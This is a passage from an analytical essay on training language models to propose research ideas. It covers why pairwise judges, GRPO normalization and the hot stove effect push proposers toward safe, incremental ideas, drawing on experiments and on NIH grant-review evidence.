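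Another of their tests comes closest to the judge's job in training a proposer, because language models wrote both ideas in each pair. The judge agreed with human experts on 52% of the 50 pairs, which is about chance. The experts' choices are only opinions, and the judge had not been trained on descriptions in this format. Still, the result casts doubt on the reward that the proposer learned from.

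Xin and colleagues trained their own judge on citation pairs, review scores and synthetic comparisons. The table compares it with the other three.

| Judge | Basis for the labels | Training pairs | Accuracy | Untrained model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Wins on more benchmarks | 6,000 | 77.0% | GPT-4.1, 51.9% |
| Leaderboard study | Higher score on one benchmark | about 10,600 | 77.1% | GPT-5, 61.1% |
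| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 720,341 | 82.7% | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 81.6% |
| Xin and colleagues | Reviews, citations and synthetic comparisons | 19,670 | 72.4% (citation pairs) | GPT-5.5, 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Each study excludes close calls in its own way, and excluding more of them makes a judge look better.

### Expected impact and win rate

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over all future years. A good proposer is one whose ideas have a high expected impact, averaged over seed papers. But training rewards the win rate, which can rank proposers differently from average impact. Suppose one proposer's ideas for three seed papers would receive 10 citations each, and another's would receive 9, 9 and 1,000. The first proposer wins two of the three comparisons, although its average is 10 and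 the other's is about 339.

In an appendix, Tong and colleagues argue that their definitions need only the order of papers by impact, not the size of that impact. This is true of their definition of a good judge, which depends only on which of two papers has more impact, but not of their definition of a good proposer, which uses an average and therefore depends on sizes.

The win-rate reward also has a ceiling. If a judge ranks eight ideas consistently, the ideas' rewards are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The best of eight poor ideas therefore gets the same reward as the Transformer would have gotten against seven poor ideas.

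Tong and colleagues define a perfect judge as one that compares expected citations and so prefers the idea with the higher mean. Expected citations can't be observed, so the labels come from the citations each paper happened to receive. A judge trained on these labels learns which kind of idea usually gets more citations, which may not be the kind with the higher mean.

In the running example, a safe idea saves 1 day half the time and a bold idea saves 200 days once in 200 tries. Comparing the results of the two ideas can give three kinds of outcome.

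| Outcome | Chance | Winner | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe idea succeeds, bold idea fails | 49.75% | Safe | 1 |
| Both fail | 49.75% | Tie | 0 |
| Bold idea succeeds | 0.5% | Bold | 199 or 200 |

With ties excluded, the safe idea wins 99% of the comparisons, although the bold one is worth twice as much on average. If the descriptions give no clue to which bold ideas will succeed, a judge is most accurate when it always chooses the safe one. If this judge supplied the reward, a bold idea grouped with seven safe ones would score zero. The labels would be the same whether a bold success saved 2 days or 200,000.

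More data would not correct this. Many judges, including Xin and colleagues', give each idea a score r through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A large difference in scores does not necessarily mean a large difference in value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that, when the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to give every option any score, the scores rank the options exactly by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor, which voting theorists call the Borda score. The paper is about people's preferences between chatbot answers, but the proof works for any source of comparisons. In the running example, the model would score the safe idea 4.6 points higher than the bold one, however much a bold success saved.

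An idea's Borda score also depends on which other ideas it is compared with. Suppose idea A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 55%, while B beats C in 90%. B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 57.5%, so B ranks first. Without C, A ranks first. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can distort scores in the same way, and that language models produce many of them. A proposer that writes many variations on one weak idea could therefore change which of its other ideas scores highest.

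### Keeping the size of the payoff

Predicting the logarithm of the payoff keeps some information about size, but it still rates the safe idea far higher in the running example. The bold idea would match it only if a success saved about 2^100 days, or roughly 10^30.

Economists distinguish ordinal data, which give only an order, from cardinal data, which also give amounts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another slightly improves the style of two answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, and the comparisons don't record that the medical correction matters far more.

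Their remedy was to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and labelers reported that giving an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on which answer won.

When two research ideas are compared, the data often already show how much better one did than the other. A results table gives each method's score, and a citation database gives each paper's citation count. Converting these numbers into pairwise labels preserves which idea did better but discards the size of the difference.

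Weighting each pair by its gap would restore the information about size that pairwise labels leave out. In the running example, the safe idea's wins would then contribute 0.4975 × 1 = 0.4975 days per comparison, and the bold idea's 0.005 × 199.5 = 0.9975 days. The difference is 0.5 days, which matches the true difference between the two means. But one comparison in 200 would carry two thirds of the total weight, so the judge would again depend on a few breakthroughs and lose the stability that unweighted wins get from ignoring size.

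### The case for comparisons

Comparisons can be better data than scores, even though they hold less detail. Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that comparisons are scores with information removed only if people make the same kind of errors when they score as when they compare. Its experiments show that the kinds of errors differ.

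Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and editorial board members to sort short pitches of management papers into four tiers, according to the standing of the journal that had published each paper. The experts agreed moderately well on which pitches were better, but they drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, so their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance.

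Language models also had trouble placing the management pitches in the correct tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 38.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When it saw two pitches together, it picked the one from the better journal 77.3% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to predict tiers reached 84.3% on the same pairs, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning, although its fine-tuning included no comparisons. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from using an absolute scale.

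Gong and colleagues also trained models for seven other social sciences. Across all eight fields, the best model for each recognized 63% of the pitches from top-tier journals, compared with 11% for Gemini. This is useful for finding good papers, but journal tiers, like pairwise wins, don't record how much better one paper is than another, so a revolutionary paper and a merely solid one in the same top journal get the same label.

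Journal decisions can also reflect reputation and fashion. *Merit or networks?* (2026) uses an evaluator trained on journal tiers to study what determines where research is published, and describes this as partly circular. Only 42 of the study's 6,208 papers were in the evaluator's training data, but the method would be partly circular even with no overlap, because the evaluator's standard of quality comes from the journals.

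Measured results such as citation counts contain no scoring error by a human rater, so the case for comparing them in pairs is different. The main advantages are that wins need no common unit and that no single result can dominate training. In Tong and colleagues' work, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, so having a large number of pairs does help.

Designers can also choose pairs with large gaps, which makes the labels more reliable and gives big successes more influence. But the choice of threshold can determine which kind of idea wins. If a designer kept only pairs that differ by more than 1 day, every remaining pair in the running example would contain a successful bold idea, so bold ideas would win all of them. The same would happen if bold ideas succeeded only once in 2,000 tries, when they would be worth a fifth as much as safe ideas. With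 the original odds, the designer would also have to discard 199 comparisons for every one kept. A percentage threshold, like Tong and colleagues' 30%, doesn't help by itself. In percentage terms, 1 day is infinitely more than zero, so the threshold wouldn't remove any pairs of a safe idea and a failed bold one.

The best argument for pairwise training is that the same features may predict both modest and large successes. Suppose the logarithm of each idea's payoff follows a bell curve, and all the curves have the same width. Then the idea with the higher center wins more often and also has the higher mean payoff. A judge trained on wins would therefore learn the right order from ordinary results alone.

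This no longer holds when the widths differ. Suppose one idea's curve has a center of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's has a center of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The first idea wins 69% of the time, but the second has a mean payoff 2.4 times as high. The surprising papers that Zhang and Evans studied had widely spread outcomes, which is some evidence that widths differ among real ideas. A judge trained on wins could learn to avoid such papers even if their average payoff were higher.

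### Tests that would measure the loss

Measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each size of gap can show whether it has this problem. In the running example, a judge that always chooses the safe idea is right in every pair with a gap of 1 day and wrong in every pair with a gap of 199 days or more. Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this pattern, because it is still 99%.

Of the four studies, only the leaderboard study breaks accuracy down by how far apart the two scores in a pair are. It measures the gap in standard deviations of all the scores on that leaderboard.

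| Gap between the scores | Test pairs | Fine-tuned model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 494 | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| About 2 | 284 | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| About 3 | 91 | 84.6% | 56.0% |

The fine-tuned model does better on pairs with larger score gaps, which supports the idea that ordinary results can teach a judge to recognize clear winners. Its performance shows no sign of improving further as the gap grows from 2 to 3 standard deviations, though 91 pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Benchmark scores are also capped, so we can learn little about breakthroughs from these gaps.

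Xin and colleagues' results are less encouraging about judging strong ideas. They examined how evaluators scored conference submissions at four levels of quality. Most of the existing evaluators clearly separated the worst submissions from the ordinary rejected ones, but had trouble telling the better ones apart. A judge can reach respectable pairwise accuracy just by learning to recognize bad ideas, but a laboratory that wants breakthroughs has to choose among ideas that all look good.

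One way to account for the size of the gaps is to add up the gaps in the pairs the judge gets right and divide by the total gap across all pairs. In the running example, this share is 33% for a judge that always chooses the safe idea and 67% for one that always chooses the bold idea, even though their ordinary accuracies are 99% and 1%. For a ranking, the equivalent is the share of all citations that go to the top-ranked papers. Li and Jacobson reported this measure for a predictor trained on the logarithm of citations, but none of the four pairwise studies reports it for its judge.

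Tong and colleagues could run both tests without collecting new data, since they have the citation count of every paper in their pairs. In a stricter version, the judge would rank every paper from one subfield and month, including those with similar counts. They could then compare the total citations of the judge's top 1% with those of the top 1% chosen by a predictor trained on citation counts. If the judge's picks had as many citations, it would matter little in practice that its labels leave out how much more one paper was cited than the other, at least for finished papers.

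## Why a model trained on results drifts toward safe, incremental ideas

A proposer trained on measured payoffs receives the size of each success, which pairwise labels leave out. If a bold idea saves 200 days of computing, its reward can be 200 times that of an idea that saves one day. The proposer can still end up suggesting mostly safe ideas. It may stop proposing bold ideas before one succeeds, the training algorithm may cancel out the size of a success, and complicated ideas may get no reward because their code never runs.

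### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats whatever has worked keeps choosing the options it overrates, so further results correct those estimates, but it stops choosing the options it underrates, so those estimates stay wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. They concluded that learning from experience works against risky and novel options, even if the learner has no dislike of risk.

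Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives a simple model of the effect. A learner tries an option k times and averages the payoffs, which follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the average is above zero, the learner tries the option h more times, and if it is below zero, only l more times. The learner then averages all the payoffs. When h is larger than l, the final average is on average too low by

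σ√k · (h − l) / (√(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h))

With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the estimate is 0.14σ too low on average, and 59% of learners underestimate the true value. When the first two results average 1 above the true value, ten more results shrink that gap to about 1/6 on average, but when they average 1 below it, the learner sees only one more result, which shrinks the gap to 2/3 on average. The average error is proportional to σ, so it is largest for options with the most variable payoffs.

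Denrell proves that the error has the same direction for any payoff distribution, as long as better early results lead to more trials. Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly avoid the error on average, but when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, most of them still end up with estimates below the prior mean. The error also occurs when the learner tries an option less often without abandoning it, which makes Denrell's model relevant to reinforcement learning. An algorithm such as GRPO rarely rules an idea out, but it makes ideas like the failed ones less likely, so the model being trained tries fewer of them.

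The effect can be severe for bold ideas. Suppose a learner knows that safe ideas save 0.5 days on average. It tries 100 bold ideas, each with a 1 in 200 chance of saving 200 days, and from then on picks whichever kind has the higher average so far. In 61% of cases, none of the 100 bold ideas succeeds, and the learner never tries another. Some learners that do have a success give up later. For example, a learner with one success abandons bold ideas after 400 tries if it hasn't had a second. In total, about 70% of these learners settle permanently on safe ideas, although bold ideas save twice as much time on average.

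Experiments with people show a similar pattern. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, and the other gave 32 points one time in ten, for an average of 3.2. The students pressed the button with the higher average only 22% of the time.

Another possible explanation for this result is that people judge from small samples, in which the 32 seldom appears. A second game separated the two explanations. One button paid 4 points 80% of the time, and the other always paid 3. Relying on small samples should lead people to choose the risky button, which usually pays more, while the hot stove effect should lead them to choose the sure one. The students chose the risky button 48% of the time, and Fujikawa concludes that the two effects are about equally important.

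Denrell and March found that a learner that adapts slowly or imprecisely is less prone to the effect, but also persists longer with options that really are bad. In reinforcement learning, a designer can slow adaptation by lowering the learning rate or penalizing movement away from the original model. Either change gives bold ideas more time to succeed but also wastes more computing on bad ones.

### How GRPO cancels the size of a success

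Suppose one idea in a GRPO group of G ideas saves R days and all the others save nothing. The mean reward is R/G and the standard deviation is R√(G − 1)/G, so the successful idea's advantage is

(R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

The payoff R cancels, so in a group of 128, the one success has an advantage of about 11.3 whether it saves 1 day or 200. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage would be about 1 for the 1-day success and 198 for the 200-day success. The division therefore makes the advantage of a lone 1-day success about 11 times larger and that of a lone 200-day success about 18 times smaller.

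*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The model then learns exactly what it would have learned from a pairwise label.

A larger group shows how this can push the model away from the better kind of idea. Suppose the model proposes 64 safe ideas and 64 bold ones. The sum of the bold ideas' advantages roughly measures how strongly the update pushes the model toward proposing more of them. The table assumes that half of the safe ideas succeed, which is their average rate.

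| Bold successes in the group | Share of groups | Total push toward bold ideas, mean subtraction only | The same after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | −16 | −37 |
| One | 23% | +84 | +4.8 |
| Two or more | 4% | about +195 | about +7.6 |
| Average over all groups | | +16 | −25 |

With mean subtraction alone, the average push toward the bold ideas is +16, which is the right direction. After the division it is about −25, so training moves the model toward the safe ideas, even though they are worse.

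Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage within a group by the same number, so it can't change which ideas training favors in that group. The overall effect on bold ideas changes sign because that number differs between groups. A group without a bold success has a standard deviation of only 0.43, so the division more than doubles the push against bold ideas. One bold success raises the standard deviation to 17.6, and the division then removes most of the push toward bold ideas.

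A larger payoff wouldn't help, since the average push would stay at about −25 even if each bold success saved a million days. The success rate matters much more. With a payoff of 200 days, bold ideas would have to succeed nearly 3% of the time before the average push favored them, and they would then be worth about 11 times as much as safe ideas. A designer could also use bigger groups, since these more often include a success. At the original success rate, a group split evenly between bold and safe ideas would need about 1,300 ideas before the average push favored the bold ones.

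### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it omits the division. An older method called RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others, also avoids it. Bay and Yearick show that the two methods' advantage estimates differ only by a constant factor.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps when outcomes depend partly on luck. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict the probability of uncertain events. The division made the models overconfident, while training without it was approximately unbiased. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of a model's answers when the rewards were noisy scores from another model, but made little difference when rewards were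 sparse and free of noise.

The division can also be useful. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct answers and another for correct formatting. The model formatted 76% of its answers correctly with the division and 0% without it, although accuracy was nearly the same. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. Designers often want to give rare successes extra weight when every success is worth the same, but the division does harm when the rare successes also earn large rewards.

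Subtracting only the mean gives a push that is right on average but varies widely between groups. In the example, its standard deviation is about 56, more than three times its average of 16. In about one training run in five, the first five groups would contain no bold success, and all five updates would push the model toward safe ideas.

The hot stove effect can then set in. If those updates cut the number of bold ideas per group from 64 to 8, the average wait for the next bold success grows from about 4 groups to about 25. The average push toward bold ideas falls from 16 to under 4, because each group contains fewer bold ideas to learn from. So a designer who drops the division still has to keep the model proposing bold ideas long enough for some to succeed.

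### Ideas whose code doesn't run

An idea can earn a reward only if someone turns it into working code. If the code runs with probability e and the average reward when it runs is r, the expected reward is e × r. Suppose safe ideas save an average of 0.5 days when their code runs, and bold ideas save 1 day. Suppose also that the code runs 84% of the time for safe ideas but 42% for bold ones, because they are more complicated. Both kinds then save 0.42 days on average, so the bold ideas lose their advantage.

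An idea's chance of running can depend heavily on which model writes the code. Si and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose ways to improve a training recipe, and 84% of its ideas ran when it also wrote the code, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code. Most failures involved complicated changes or outside software that the system didn't support.

Scoring a failed run as zero is reasonable if the goal is to find ideas that the current system can use. But it also trains the proposer to avoid ideas that the current coding model can't implement. If a better coding model replaced the current one, the proposer would still avoid those ideas, even when the new model could implement them.

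The penalty for a failed run was especially harsh in one of Si and colleagues' tasks, where the proposer had to improve the nanoGPT training program. The reward was 1 divided by the final loss. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that changed nothing would earn about 0.307. The lowest loss in any of their searches was 3.141, which would earn 0.318. A failed run therefore earned 0.307 less than changing nothing, while the best improvement earned only 0.011 more. Even an idea that good needed a 96% chance of running for its expected reward to match that of changing nothing.

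This penalty would disappear if failed runs received the same reward as the unmodified program. However, the model could then earn more reward by proposing code that crashes than by proposing workable ideas that perform slightly worse than that program.

### What happened when Si and colleagues trained on results

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to propose ideas for two tasks. The first was to improve a GRPO recipe for training a small model in mathematics, with the small model's accuracy on test problems as the reward. Each round tested 256 ideas, using one processor per idea. The second was the nanoGPT task, with 128 ideas per round and 25 minutes of training per idea.

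For every idea, the automated executor had a coding model write ten versions of the code change in parallel and revise any that didn't fit the existing program. The executor then ran the first version that fit. Even code that fit could crash during the experiment, in which case the idea received no reward.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on nanoGPT. The best reward in each round, however, showed no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues argue that the best reward matters more than the average, because science benefits more from one breakthrough than from many decent ideas.

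The proposed ideas also became much less varied. In the first nanoGPT round, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two proposals. One replaced RMSNorm, a method of keeping the network's internal signals in a steady range, with the similar LayerNorm, and the other averaged the model's weights over several recent points in training. By round 68, 119 of the 128 were versions of these two. In a summary for the ICML conference, Si and colleagues call these proposals "safe, simple ideas".

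The reasoning that the model wrote before each idea also got shorter quickly during training, although the ideas themselves stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues found that the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning were less likely to run successfully than the 30% with the shortest. They suspect that long reasoning led to complicated ideas, which failed more often, so the model learned to reason less.

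More reliable code could explain the whole increase in average reward, even if the ideas did not improve. If every idea that ran had matched the unmodified program, then based on the average rewards, the share of ideas that ran would have risen from 53% to 71% in mathematics and from 63% to 80% on nanoGPT.

Dividing by the standard deviation probably had little to do with the collapse, and it isn't clear that the training runs included this step. Si and colleagues say they used standard GRPO, but they trained through Thinking Machines' Tinker service, and the company describes GRPO as subtracting the group mean, without mentioning division. Its *Tutorial 402* treats normalization as a setting to tune. In any case, the division does harm when the standard deviation differs greatly between groups, but under the simplifying assumption above, the nanoGPT figure would have fallen only from about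 0.15 to 0.12.

Heavy-tailed payoffs can't have played much part either, because neither reward allowed for them. The best program from Si and colleagues' searches reached the nanoGPT speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the unmodified program, but this 1.8-fold speedup would have raised the reward by less than 4%. A crash would have lowered the proposer's reward far more than a breakthrough would have raised it, so learning to avoid crashes was the sensible response. The experiment is good evidence that outcome training can make a model converge on reliable ideas, but it can't show what the same training would do if a few ideas had rewards hundreds of times larger than the rest.

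Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task. They added ideas from the previous round to the prompt, rewarded longer output, and penalized ideas worded like earlier ones. The length reward kept the reasoning from getting shorter, and the similarity penalty kept the wording varied, but neither clearly improved results. They stopped all three trials early, so these were weak tests. Objectives that reward the best idea in a group instead of the average one address the problem more directly.

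### The evolutionary search did better

Si and colleagues also used the executor for an evolutionary search, which improves ideas without retraining the model. After each round, the system put some earlier ideas into the prompts for the next. At first, half of the new prompts showed the model ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the system asked for variants that combined their strengths. In the other half, it showed a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The share of this second kind of prompt fell over time.

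Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had assigned the same problem. The nanoGPT result of 19.7 minutes was a large improvement over the baseline but much slower than the best human record at the time, about 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, the search clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas independently, so the model was using earlier results.

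A search like this is partly protected against the drift because it keeps every idea that beat the baseline, so a rare success stays available however many failures follow. Reinforcement learning keeps no such list, and many later updates can outweigh the effect of one success. But model strength confounds the comparison, because the searches used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B.

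The searches narrowed too. Claude Sonnet found its best mathematics recipe in round 2 by removing two of GRPO's standard safeguards and carefully tuning the settings. In later rounds it kept returning to this recipe without improving on it. GPT-5 also leveled off early. Only Claude Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Si and colleagues sorted the search's ideas into tuning ideas, which only changed existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which needed new code. The table gives the results for each kind, measured by accuracy in mathematics (higher is better) and loss on nanoGPT (lower is better).

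| Task and model | Share of ideas that were algorithmic | Average: tuning | Average: algorithmic | Best: tuning | Best: algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-5 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics, Claude Sonnet | 58.9% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics, Claude Opus | 96.3% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| nanoGPT, GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
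| nanoGPT, Claude Sonnet | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| nanoGPT, Claude Opus | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

GPT-5's ideas for nanoGPT show the conflict most clearly. Its tuning ideas had an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the unmodified program's, while its algorithmic ideas averaged 3.894, which is much worse. But its best idea was algorithmic. A learner that chose between the two kinds by average result would keep the tuning ideas and discard the algorithmic ones, including the best idea.

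The pattern appears in three of the six rows, where algorithmic ideas had a worse average but a better best result than tuning ideas. In another row they were better on both measures, and Claude Sonnet's best mathematics result came from tuning. The number of ideas of each kind also differed. For nanoGPT, for example, GPT-5 proposed about 677 algorithmic ideas and about 123 tuning ideas. The best of 677 will tend to beat the best of 123 even if the two kinds are equally good, so a fair comparison would draw the same number of ideas from each.

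### Narrowing without failed runs

A second training experiment shows that a model's ideas can narrow even when no code runs during training. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer on the histories of software repositories, which record each change to a program and what became of it. They first trained the proposer to imitate successful changes. They then used past successes and failures to train a second model, the verifier, to predict how useful a change would be, and used its predictions as the proposer's reward in GRPO.

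Zou and colleagues had a language model sort the proposed ideas into families of methods. During GRPO training, the number of families fell and the most common family took a growing share. Measures of variety across families changed by 18–29%, while those of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%. Checking only for differences in wording would have missed most of the narrowing. This may be one reason Si and colleagues' penalty on similar wording achieved so little.

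The model became more successful at proposing ideas from its most common family and less successful with rarer ones. On its training task, both the average reward and the highest reward among eight ideas rose. This differs from Si and colleagues' result, but these rewards were the verifier's predictions, which no experiment had confirmed. On tasks outside the training data, the average fell slightly and the highest of eight hardly changed.

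A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers. With the one that put 55% of pairs of ideas in the right order, the most common family made up 49.1% of the ideas. That share rose to 58.8% with the verifier that was right on 67% of pairs, and to 62.5% with the one that was right on 83%. Errors in the reward therefore don't explain the narrowing. Rebalancing the training examples across families didn't prevent it.

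To maximize its average reward on a single prompt, a model should always give the idea with the highest expected reward, even if that idea's lead is small. A better verifier identifies that idea more consistently. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) develops a mathematical theory along these lines, in which training on a single reward number, including with GRPO, is enough to reduce variety. This loss of variety doesn't depend on heavy tails. If bold ideas had higher average rewards and those averages were estimated accurately, the same pressure would make the model converge on bold ideas.

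Narrowing and caution are different problems, although they often occur together. Zou and colleagues describe a case of both. In a recommender system, which picks products to show a customer, changing the loss function can improve the test score quickly. Modeling each user's separate interests may bring a smaller gain at first but more value over repeated rounds of development. A verifier trained on immediate gains would favor changing the loss function.

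A model that narrows its range of ideas can also still get good results. When Zou and colleagues tested ideas on a real recommender system, the first idea from their 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. A correction that lowers the rewards for families of ideas that usually score well barely changed the model's rate, but it raised the chance of at least one success in three ideas from 79% to 83%. These are success rates, so they don't show whether the model gave up larger gains to achieve them.

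### Habits that agents have before training on results

Agents that have never trained on research outcomes also favor ideas close to existing work, so outcome training doesn't cause every safe proposal. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. Each agent started from five related papers. Tang and Yang converted the ideas and human papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distances between them.

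The average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers that cited those same papers were (0.410). All the prompts included a request for novel ideas, and some for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The difference in breadth is modest, and some of it might come from language models' uniform writing style. Distance also doesn't measure payoff, since a distant idea may be bad.

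In a smaller study, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for recent machine-learning projects. One step in each pair came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. When models consistently rejected the authors' step, one recurring pattern was that they preferred scaling up or generalizing the existing result to pursuing a new method or application. This might reflect a taste for incremental work, but Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of step was available, and scaling up can be very valuable.

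Agents that run experiments show a clearer preference for routine improvements. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 12 hours and eight processors to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average. Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering, such as tuning learning rates or enlarging the model, and the agents soon settled into testing small variations.

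Incremental ideas can produce large gains, especially on problems that few people have tried to optimize. On a task about electrical power flow, Claude Opus reduced the error by 64.4%, mainly by adding the test's own error measure to the training objective and adjusting other training settings.

AI-made improvements to the nanoGPT speedrun have mostly been shallow too. By March 2026, its list credited AI systems with helping on four records. One of these records came from replacing slow Python loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2% of the training time, and another came from combining two processor operations, which saved about 0.9%. Both savings were only slightly below the later records' average of 1.3%. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, the successful changes included new constants for the AdamW optimizer, and Karpathy found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

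None of these agents had been trained on the payoffs of research ideas, but other training may have shaped their behavior. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* cites a study in which versions of Llama 2 trained to be helpful and safe produced far less varied stories and ideas than the original model. An agent might also favor small changes because it has only 12 hours, or because small changes reliably improve its score on the task.

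In Si and colleagues' nanoGPT experiment, training on results greatly strengthened a preference the model already had. Its two favorite proposals made up 40% of its ideas before training and 93% afterward.

Better instructions can weaken such habits without retraining. Zhong, Li and colleagues gave their agents written guidance on generating research ideas and managing experiments, along with scheduled checklists. Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and OpenAI Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents also tried more varied ideas that drew more on the science of each problem. The guidance also helped them use their computing time better, so bolder ideas may not explain all of the gain. Still, the same models could do more than their default behavior suggested. A proposer that starts outcome training with more varied ideas has more chances to find a rare success before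 training narrows its choices.

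## What scientists, funders and companies show about learning from rare successes

Scientists have long complained that funders who pay for results end up paying for safe work, and AI agents show a similar caution. Records of human research are a useful comparison because they follow ideas for a decade or more, far longer than any experiment on AI proposers has run.

### Whether experts foresee the largest successes

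In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a change to how the search engine Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority among hundreds of proposals, and it waited more than six months. Then an engineer who saw how little code it needed ran an A/B test. Within hours, revenue rose so much that it set off an alert that usually signals a bug. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that the change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, which was more than any other idea in Bing's history.

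Expert reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, made a similar mistake in 1980. Mario Capecchi sought funding for three projects, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) retell in *Incentives and Creativity*. The reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi worked almost entirely on the third project anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

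These stories show that experts can miss a breakthrough, but they don't show how often, because people rarely retell stories about low-rated ideas that failed. Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10–20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results, so a manager there who expects an idea to fail is usually right.

In 2015 two economists published a much larger test, based on 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists had given each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best. The economists compared these scores with the citations each grant's papers later received. The median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291, so the payoffs were quite unequal.

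The economists compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, received 15% fewer citations. The gap was wider for rarer successes. These grants produced 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. The reviewers had therefore noticed something the applicants' records didn't show, and it was most useful for predicting the biggest successes.

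Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, disputed this reading. They analyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. It distinguished grants above the median from those below it with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all. Two earlier studies, one of more than 400 grants and one of 1,492, had found no relationship between scores and productivity.

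Both sides can be right, because a score that is almost useless for predicting how any single grant will do can still help a funder who picks thousands. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each percentile point of improvement in the score went with about 9.6 more citations, so ten points went with 96, a third of the average grant's total. They didn't adjust for the year of the grant, and they suspect that changing citation habits explain part of this. Their AUC also measures only how well scores separate grants above the median from those below it, which has little to do with spotting breakthroughs. Samples of 400 or 1,492 grants are small for detecting a weak relationship in such unequal data.

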